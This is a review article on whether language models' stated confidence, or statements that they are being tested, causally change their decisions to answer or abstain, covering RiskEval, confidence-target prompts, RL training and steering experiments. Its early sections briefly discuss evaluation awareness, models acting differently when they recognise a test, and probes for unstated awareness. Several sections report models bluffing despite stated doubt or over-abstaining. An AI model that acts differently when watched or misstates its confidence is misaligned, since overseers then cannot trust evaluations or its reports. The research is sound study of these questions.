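# Does a language model's stated uncertainty, or a statement that it is being tested, change what it does?

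## What it would take for a statement to change behaviour

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of that text is about the model itself, such as how sure it is of an answer, whether the task looks like a test, or whether it has already tried the same fix. Users and evaluators can also tell it such things. A declaration is an explicit statement, by a model or to it, about its uncertainty, its situation or its past behaviour. Experiments can test whether a model that admits doubt also acts with more care, as seems natural to expect, but their results are easy to misread.

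*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that stated a scoring rule: a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a stated number of points, and the reply "ABSTAIN" earns nothing. Imagine that a wrong answer loses ten points, and a model says it is 60% sure but answers anyway. If the 60% is accurate, answering earns an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points, compared with zero for abstaining. Answering is the better choice only when the model is more than 10/11 sure, or about 91%, so this model acted as if it were much more confident than it said.

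That transcript doesn't show why. The model may have written 60% because the prompt required a number, while basing its decision on a higher estimate, which Wang and colleagues concede is possible. The 60% may instead be a fair estimate that played no part in the decision. Or it may have played a part, but training has given the model a tendency to answer that outweighs the points in the prompt.

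Declarations vary by speaker as well as by content, and the speaker matters for what a change of behaviour would mean.

| Speaker | Uncertainty | Test status | Repeated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "I am 60% sure." | "This looks like an evaluation." | "I have already run this command twice." |
| User | "Your last answer is wrong." | "Don't worry, this is only a test." | "You keep giving me the same fix." |
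| Evaluator | A line of doubt that the evaluator writes into the model's reasoning | An opening instruction that the scenario is real | A list of subjects on which the model has often failed |

A user who objects to an answer may have information the model lacks, so it can be reasonable for the model to give way. The model's own "60% sure" adds no outside information, because the same network produced it from the same prompt. An evaluator can insert text into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there, which ordinary users usually cannot do.

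### Confidence, calibration and awareness

Verbal confidence is the probability or grade of certainty that a model states when someone asks how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses two versions, a ten-step scale of labels and a number from 0 to 100, and compares them with log-probability confidence, which is calculated without asking the model how sure it is. Before writing each token, a model gives every candidate token a score. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can convert the scores z of the option letters into probabilities. The probability of option A is exp(z_A/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all the options, where T is a constant that flattens or sharpens the result. The confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large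 Language Models*, add a sampling measure based on repeated answers to the same question. They use several measures because researchers have not agreed on a best one.

These measures need not agree. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that a verbal statement of certainty can either report an estimate produced by a separate method or be the way the estimate is made. In the second case, there may have been no figure anywhere in the model until the model was prompted for one.

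Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy of them are right. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case (for confidence, usually a correct answer) above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A model that gives 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A model that gives 99% confidence when right and 98% when wrong has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated if it makes many mistakes. Abstention means declining to answer or handing the question to someone else. A fixed rule such as "abstain below 91%" requires calibration near the cutoff, while sending the least certain tenth of answers to a human requires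 only good ranking.

Much of the evidence concerns the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. This awareness is stated, or "verbalized" as papers usually call it, when the model writes it in its trace or answer. To look for unstated awareness, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as "this is a test" from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to those activations to strengthen or weaken a state, then watch what the model does.

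### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) distinguished between monitoring and control in human learning, a distinction that several studies of language models have since borrowed. They divide cognition into an object level, which does the work (searching memory for a name, say), and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information to the meta-level about how the work is going, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops an activity. A student who judges that she has not yet learned a chapter is monitoring, and if she goes on studying it for that reason, she is exercising control.

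Having information about a system and having power over it are logically independent, though in people they often occur together. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has the information but not the power. If the 60% in the quiz was accurate but did not affect the decision, the model was in the same position.

Nelson and Narens also treat introspective reports as data that need explaining, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts. But they insist that a system can use even imperfect introspection to change its own behaviour. A model's statement could therefore govern what the model does despite being badly calibrated, and even perfect calibration would not guarantee that it had any effect.

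*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the scheme to language models and lists three combinations: monitoring without control, control without monitoring (a blanket policy, such as withdrawing every answer), and the two working together. After each answer, Cacioli asks the model to keep or withdraw it, then subtracts the withdrawal rate on correct answers from the rate on incorrect ones. A clearly positive difference indicates that the decision to withdraw is sensitive to error. A difference near zero is harder to interpret, because a model that keeps every answer might detect its errors without acting on them, or might not detect them at all. Only a separate measure of monitoring, such as the AUROC of the model's confidence, can distinguish these cases.

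A model's stated confidence can also change the outcome if a programmer builds a separate program to act on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats stated confidence as a passive signal until such a program reads it and decides whether to accept the answer or order another attempt.

### How earlier text can reach later text

A statement can affect the model's own later output because these language models are autoregressive, which means that each new token depends on the prompt and on all the output so far (*CausalFlip*, 2026). Once the model has written "60%", that text is part of the input for everything that follows, just as the question is.

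This allows a statement to influence what the model does later, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) notes that a token can depend on any token to its left, and that experiments are needed to find out which of these dependencies a model uses. The network may give the stated number almost no weight.

A statement cannot affect text that came before it. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools), compares three places to collect a confidence score. The model can state the score just before a tool call, as the last field of the call, or in a separate exchange outside the agent's run. A score stated before the call could change the call itself. A score in the last field comes after the call's other contents, so it could change only later steps. A score from a separate exchange cannot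 change the run unless someone feeds it back in.

A model may choose an action before it writes a statement, even if the statement appears before the action in the text. To find when a model makes its choice, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, cut its reasoning trace at many points and force it to pick an action at each. They then look for the earliest point after which its preferred action never changes. Anything the model writes after that point did not cause the preference, though it might have kept the preference from shifting.

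### Three accounts of a match between word and deed

Suppose that a model that expresses doubt also tends to abstain. The statement may cause the abstention, because the words "I am not sure" enter the context and make abstaining more likely. Some internal state of uncertainty may instead produce both the statement and, separately, the abstention. Or the model may choose to abstain first and then generate a statement that fits the choice.

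Fu and colleagues classify the relations between reasoning and answers in a similar way. In their "causal chain", the reasoning produces the answer. In their "common cause" structure, the reasoning only explains a belief the model already holds, which covers both the shared source and the afterthought. They add a "full connection", where the prompt and the reasoning both act on the answer, and an "isolation", where neither does. Real models probably mix these structures, so an experiment is more likely to find that reasoning has some influence on the answer than to find one structure alone.

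| Account | Observation only | Injecting the statement | Removing the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Statement and action go together | Action shifts | Action shifts back |
| Shared source | Statement and action go together | Action stays the same | Action stays the same |
| Afterthought | Statement and action go together | Action stays the same | Action stays the same |

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) notes that different causal structures can produce the same observations and still respond differently to interventions. The entries under observation are identical, so telling the structures apart requires an intervention. Editing the statement can show whether the words are a cause, but it cannot separate a shared source from an afterthought, because the last two rows are identical throughout. Changing the choice can separate them. For example, an experimenter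 might write a wrong answer into the transcript in the model's name and then ask how sure the model is. The model should be about as confident in the planted answer as in its own if confidence is an afterthought, and less confident if confidence comes from what the model knows about the question.

Observation can still be useful if the statement cannot influence the action. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so any agreement must come from something other than the written number. They set two conditions for treating the number as the belief behind the decision. First, it should contain everything the model knows that bears on the choice. Once the stated probability of a disease is fixed, the model's treatment decision should give no further clue to whether the patient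 has it. If it does, the model left information out of its statement. Second, the number should be action-guiding, meaning that as it rises, the model's choices move towards the actions that are worth more if the disease is present. Both conditions are needed, because an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random meets the first perfectly.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

An injected sentence may fail to change a model's behaviour because the model would not plausibly have written it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls such an edit off-policy, as when the sentence is handwritten or taken from another trace. For an on-policy edit, the researchers let the model continue from the same point many times and select continuations that express the intended meaning. The text up to that point is identical in every run, so whether doubt appears depends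 on chance. This makes it fair to compare runs with and without it, although a sentence that expresses doubt may also bring in other content. A shift in behaviour after an off-policy injection shows that the model can respond to such words, perhaps as it would to an instruction, but not whether the doubts it writes unprompted have the same effect.

Removing a sentence has the opposite weakness, because the model may write the same thought again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore delete the sentence, regenerate everything after it, and repeat until the idea no longer reappears. They call the number of rounds this takes the idea's resilience. Keeping the later text would make this a poor test, since the deleted sentence may already have influenced it. They then compare final decisions in traces where the idea never appears with decisions in traces that contain it.

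Neither kind of edit reaches a state that the model never writes down, so studying such a state calls for probes and steering. A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but Okcu and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the information when it acts. Steering tests this directly. If strengthening an internal "this is a test" direction changes behaviour while the trace never mentions a test, the internal state affects behaviour even when the model doesn't state it. A null result is weaker evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) discusses the objection that a probe may capture only one part of a richer representation, so that steering along it misses the part that governs the action. Comparing a model's stated belief with its action avoids that objection because it doesn't require finding an internal direction. However,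 as with the quiz, the stated number may not be the estimate on which the model acts.

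## Answering despite stated doubt: the RiskEval test

The quiz in the previous section comes from RiskEval, a test that Wang and colleagues built to see whether a model's decision to answer fits the confidence it states. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ.

The expected score for answering is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when the model's confidence c is at least λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that maximizes its expected score therefore answers only if its confidence reaches that threshold. The threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1, 90.9% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

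Wang and colleagues wrote the penalty into the prompt, varied it from 0.1 to 100 and kept the rest of the wording the same. They didn't tell the models the threshold, so the models had to work it out from the points. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, two of Google's Gemini Flash models and several open models, two of which reason at length before answering. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields). HLE was by far the hardest. Separate model calls extracted each decision and confidence figure and graded the answer.

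Abstention barely changed as the penalty λ rose, and the models kept answering almost every question even when the rule called for widespread abstention. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because a higher λ increases the penalty for a mistake without making one more likely.

Wang and colleagues score the decisions by policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model does what the rule prescribes for its stated confidence. Consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and dropped sharply at 10 and above. The high scores at low penalties are weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that answers every question satisfies a low threshold without considering it. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, consistency ranged from 0.12 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking to 0.62 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

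Policy consistency counts small and large violations of the rule equally. Regret measures the size of a violation by the expected points a model loses when it departs from the rule. For a stated confidence c, regret is (1 + λ) × |c − threshold| if the decision breaks the rule and zero if it follows it. Dividing by 1 + λ gives normalized regret, which for a violation is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. At λ = 10, a model that is 70% sure and answers anyway can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points, so its regret is 2.3 points and its normalized regret is 0.909 − 0.7 = 0.209.

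Both measures assume the stated confidence is accurate, so a model can do well on them by being overconfident. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest normalized regret on HLE at high penalties, 0.025, because its stated confidence averaged 93.5% and so seldom fell far below the threshold. Its actual score, also divided by 1 + λ, was −0.79, where answering every question wrong would score just above −1.

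### A reminder, and a rule applied from outside

A second version of the prompt told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough to answer. The results hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have an ingrained tendency to answer that simple prompting can't easily override.

The prompts could also explain this result. Both versions asked the model to "provide your best answer", which discourages abstaining, and both asked for its confidence after the answer. A model that follows that order decides whether to answer before it writes its confidence, unless it has already settled on a figure in its reasoning. RiskEval therefore shows a mismatch between the model's decisions and its stated confidence, but it doesn't test whether stating the confidence first would have changed those decisions. In a different set-up, *Causal Evidence that Language Models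 use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models tested.

Wang and colleagues then used code outside the model to decide when to abstain. The code kept an answer if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold and replaced it with an abstention if not, using only that confidence and the penalty. On HLE at high penalties, this raised every model's normalized score by between 0.31 and 0.69. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

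### Did the models know?

Wang and colleagues interpret these gains as a sign that models often "know" they may be wrong but fail to act on it. On HLE, the evidence for this is weak. Even with the rule applied, all ten models scored below zero at high penalties, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Much of the gain probably came from abstaining more often, rather than from choosing better when to abstain.

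The models' stated confidence was also poorly calibrated. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On HLE, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini stated 91% confidence on average and had an error of 0.84, which puts its accuracy at roughly 7%.

Confidence scores can be badly scaled and still rank answers well. Wang and colleagues tested the ranking by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, that average is about the same as plain accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash reached 0.53 on HLE, against a plain accuracy of about 0.39, so its confidence was informative. GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.05, no better than its plain accuracy. On these questions, then, some models had useful information about which of their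 answers were likely to be wrong and could have used it when deciding whether to answer, but at least one had almost none.

The other two question sets are a better test because the stated confidence on them was closer to actual accuracy. The table shows four contrasting cases, each averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Normalized score, own decisions | Normalized score, rule applied |
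|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano, HLE | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, HLE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-nano, GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

GPT-5-mini on GPQA fits the "knows but does not act" reading best. Its confidence was close to its accuracy, it broke the rule on 84% of questions, and obeying the rule would have eliminated its losses. That improvement would have come mostly from not answering. The resulting score of 0.007 is barely above zero, but right answers add little to the normalized score when penalties are this high. At λ = 10, a right answer adds only 1/11, or 0.09.

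On HLE, by contrast, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the best policy consistency of the ten models but one of the worst scores under the rule, because it was confident in answers that were mostly wrong. Making it act more consistently with its stated confidence would not have fixed that.

On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano answered nearly every question even though its stated confidence implied that it should abstain. That confidence averaged 81%, below every threshold in this range, but its answers were nearly always correct, so abstaining would have lowered its score. RiskEval can't show whether the decision to answer drew on a better estimate than the one the model wrote down, or whether the model simply answers everything and did well here because the questions were easy.

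In these results, models' decisions therefore often don't match their stated confidence, and RiskEval measures this gap directly. Whether a model is also failing to use real knowledge depends on how accurate its stated confidence was, which varied widely between models and question sets.

### Stating the threshold in the instructions

RiskEval left the models to work out the confidence threshold from the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) had proposed stating the threshold in the test instructions, as an explicit confidence target. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is RiskEval's rule, with the penalty set from the threshold rather than the reverse. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties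 of 1, 3 and 9.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers reward bluffing when they tune their models to popular benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Earlier attempts to penalize errors mostly kept the penalty out of the instructions, so no single model can be best at every penalty. If the instructions state the target, a model can adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues want these targets added to the established benchmarks because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucination.

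Earlier work had found some evidence that stated stakes affect what models do. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal on multiple-choice questions. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), leading models refused more as the penalty for a wrong answer grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their scores. They chose better when the decision whether to answer was posed on its own, or when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

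In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) then tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. Unlike the models in RiskEval, these abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. All four had positive scores at a penalty of 1, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

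The two experiments differ in models, questions and wording, so it's unclear which difference produced the response. The same paper gives a reason to suspect the wording, because a sentence in the prompt can evidently change whether GPT-5-mini answers. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it gave no answer to 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, that fell to 1.5%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini was one of the models that almost never abstained in RiskEval.

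### More abstention without more judgement

Moon separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training, on 500 factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, raising the threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

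The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt had no scoring rule, so the jump from 20% to 91% does not by itself show that the models had become careful.

Moon also checked individual questions for contradictions. As the threshold rises, a model with fixed beliefs may stop answering a question but should never start. On average, 13.5% of questions broke this pattern when the prompt lacked the extra line, and 40% did for one model. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself have changed the models' beliefs, in which case not every reversal is an error. The near-total abstention with the line included could also be consistent with the models' beliefs, since a model that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of being right on almost every question should abstain on those questions at all three thresholds. If so, the models were far too pessimistic. With recalibrated estimates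 of their chances, they could have answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and got 71% of those right.

RiskEval did not separate poor self-knowledge from failure to act on stated doubt. Moon tried to separate them by giving the model the probability. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, the chance that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve models averaged 0.037. The separation was imperfect, since two of the four model families gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But this ability did not carry over to cases where they had to judge their own answers. Raising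 the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then changed their abstention rate by only about three points.

Like Wang and colleagues, Moon applied the threshold from outside the model. Moon asked the model in a fresh chat whether its own answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "correct" instead of its stated confidence. Moon then recalibrated that probability on questions with known answers. This method guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers, but it doesn't guarantee a better score. With calibration data from the same questions, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the method did worse than that line at 0.75, and worse than abstaining on every question.

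### Training a model to respond to the penalty

Training might teach a model the rule even if prompts don't. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried the obvious method. They put a random threshold t in the prompt for each training question and used the matching rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The method failed, as the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused too much even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

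They had more success training the model to state a confidence p with each answer and using ordinary code to compare p with t. One of their rewards is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the model states its true chance, p = q. This training improves the stated confidence, but the code, rather than the model, acts on it.

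He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the earlier failure to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half abstain. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and at 0.9 they are −9 and 0, but after the division both groups come out as −1 and +1. This removes the ninefold difference in penalty that was supposed to teach the model what the threshold means. The researchers found that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so this happened nearly all the time.

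To fix this, they skip the division. But penalties grow without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so without the division a few large penalties can dominate training. They therefore multiply all rewards at threshold p by (1 − p)^b and gradually raise b from 0 to 1 during training. This factor is the same for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it doesn't change the best decision.

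The resulting model does respond to the target in the prompt. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and about 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, abstention rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01, and kept rising past 0.90, the highest target used in training. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model's behavior no longer changed with the target.

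*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how training with penalties can also have the opposite effect, making a model abstain on everything. If the penalty λ is larger than the model's ratio of right to wrong answers, its answers lose points on average, so the first training updates favour abstaining on every question. This critical value ranged from 0.73 to 1.17 across four models in the paper, far below the penalties at issue in RiskEval. The argument assumes that models refuse when their confidence falls below a cutoff, which Moon's results give some reason to doubt.

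A learned response to the threshold may also be fragile. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although the rule requires more answers at a lower threshold. Training on four thresholds corrected this. But at a threshold of 0.75, both versions abstained on nearly every question until Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before each one, and then they answered about 93% of the time.

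He and colleagues' method has a different weakness, which is that its 81% accuracy missed the 90% target. The shortfall was much larger on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, their 30-billion-parameter model was right only 8% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the targets, about the same as for a model trained without any penalty. It abstained more often than that model and so lost fewer points to penalties, but it was little better at distinguishing the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

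## When confidence does decide whether a model answers

RiskEval's models almost never abstained, so the test could show little about how a model chooses which questions to leave unanswered. Two Google DeepMind studies used prompts that did get models to abstain, and they are the strongest evidence that confidence can guide this choice. But the confidence that affects abstention in these studies is mostly an internal state, and neither study shows that stating a confidence figure changes what a model does next.

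Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues published the earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each question came with four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar wrong one and an unrelated one.

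The model first had to pick an option and reply with only that option's number. The researchers recorded its log-probability confidence in that option. They had used another 1,000 questions to set the constant T so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. In a separate call, they showed the model its answer and asked how sure it was, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". No prompt had yet mentioned abstaining, so neither measure could be a by-product of a decision to abstain.

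The researchers then repeated the questions and let the model reply "5" to abstain. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

When GPT-4o could decline to answer, it gave 63% fewer wrong answers than when it had to answer every question, but also 53% fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

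### What predicted the abstentions

To find out what the abstentions depended on, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Confidence here is the log-probability figure from the first round, before abstaining was possible. Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that got the question right. If β_C is negative, the model abstains less as its confidence rises. The weighted sum is zero at the indifference point, where the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers put this point at about 77% confidence for GPT-4o. The change from abstaining to answering was gradual, and 10 extra percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

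The 77% figure depends on which other predictors the statistical model includes. With confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients are β₀ = 2.746 and β_C = −4.871, so the indifference point is 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The study is therefore better evidence that abstention depends on confidence than it is of GPT-4o's exact threshold.

The researchers also checked whether something other than confidence could explain the pattern. They measured how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text, and used numerical summaries of each question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty or any of these, but it still left much unexplained. A statistical model using confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means doing no better than assuming the same abstention rate for every question and 1 means perfect prediction.

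Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models, although they abstained at very different rates. The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their conclusions therefore cover only models that abstain often enough to study.

### Raising and lowering confidence from inside

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They chose it because outsiders can read and change its activations, which they can't do with GPT-4o. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they picked 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where it only slightly preferred its answer. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "high confidence" direction.

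They then added or subtracted this direction at the last token of the prompt, on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

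A mediation analysis then estimated how steering had this effect. This kind of analysis splits an effect into parts that pass through measured intermediate steps and a part that doesn't. Steering might redistribute confidence by moving probability from the abstain option to the real answers. It might also change the model's policy, so that the model abstains more or less often at the same confidence.

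The analysis estimates the effect through each route by multiplying two slopes. For the confidence route, one unit of steering shifted confidence towards the real answers by about 0.11, and one unit of that shift changed the log-odds of abstaining (the logarithm of the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering) by −5.15. Multiplying the unrounded slopes gives −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy route gives −0.22, or 26.2%. A direct effect of −0.32 remained. These three effects don't sum to the total because the logistic function is curved.

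The 67.1% is less informative than it looks. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was more probable than every real answer. The measure of redistributed confidence tracks changes in the difference between these probabilities, so it was almost certain to account for much of the effect.

The researchers built the steering direction from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may capture a general inclination to answer as well as confidence in the particular answer. They argue that a steering direction should come from the same kind of prompt they apply it to. The experiment shows that an internal state related to confidence can control abstention, but it doesn't isolate the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

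### Telling the model where to draw the line

In the last phase, the researchers stated a confidence threshold in the prompt and varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They instructed the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be correct, to answer if this exceeded the threshold, and otherwise to reply "5" to consult an all-knowing model. DeepSeek had room to write at length, but the other three models could produce only three tokens, so they could not write out any judgement of their confidence before responding.

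GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. In the fitted model, the threshold and GPT-4o's earlier confidence had effects of similar size. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about one percentage point for every ten-point rise in the threshold.

The researchers summarized each model's behaviour by the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

balance point = shift + weight × confidence.

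A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a weight of 1, so at 80% confidence its balance point would be 80%. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a weight of 1.80, which puts its balance point at the same confidence at about 46% (−97.6 + 1.80 × 80).

| Model | Abstention without a stated threshold | Indifference point without a stated threshold | Weight on own confidence | Balance point at 80% confidence |
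|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | 67% |

DeepSeek came close to the ideal at this level of confidence. The others abstained too often, GPT-4o most of all. If GPT-4o was told to answer when more than 60% sure, and it was 80% sure, it would still abstain about 61% of the time, according to the fitted model.

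Gemma's row needs a serious qualification because Gemma hardly responded to the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention at that threshold.

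The researchers chose this wording because it produced the behaviour they wanted to study, so Gemma's results show that it can follow a threshold under a favourable prompt, not that it usually does. The 20 prompts were all meant to say the same thing, but a developer who tried just one could have concluded either that Gemma follows thresholds or that it ignores them, depending on the prompt.

### What stated confidence predicts

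In all four models, the verbal rating from the first round also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for log-probability confidence, difficulty and the other measures. But the rating separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence.

Kumaran took up this puzzle in a June 2026 follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence in the answer. Later it saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know". The model gave its rating before any mention of this choice.

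Kumaran compared how well each measure of confidence predicted two outcomes on the same questions:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

A positive gap means that confidence predicts whether the model will keep its answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. For example, when Gemma 4 31B used the ten labels on SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.80 for abstention but 0.53 for correctness, barely better than guessing. For its log-probability confidence, the two AUROCs were similar, at 0.62 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness.

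The table covers four models that answered without reasoning first, each on SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder ten-option questions.

| Measure of confidence | Lowest gap | Median gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, ten labels | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| Verbal, number from 0 to 100 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Log-probability | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.14 |

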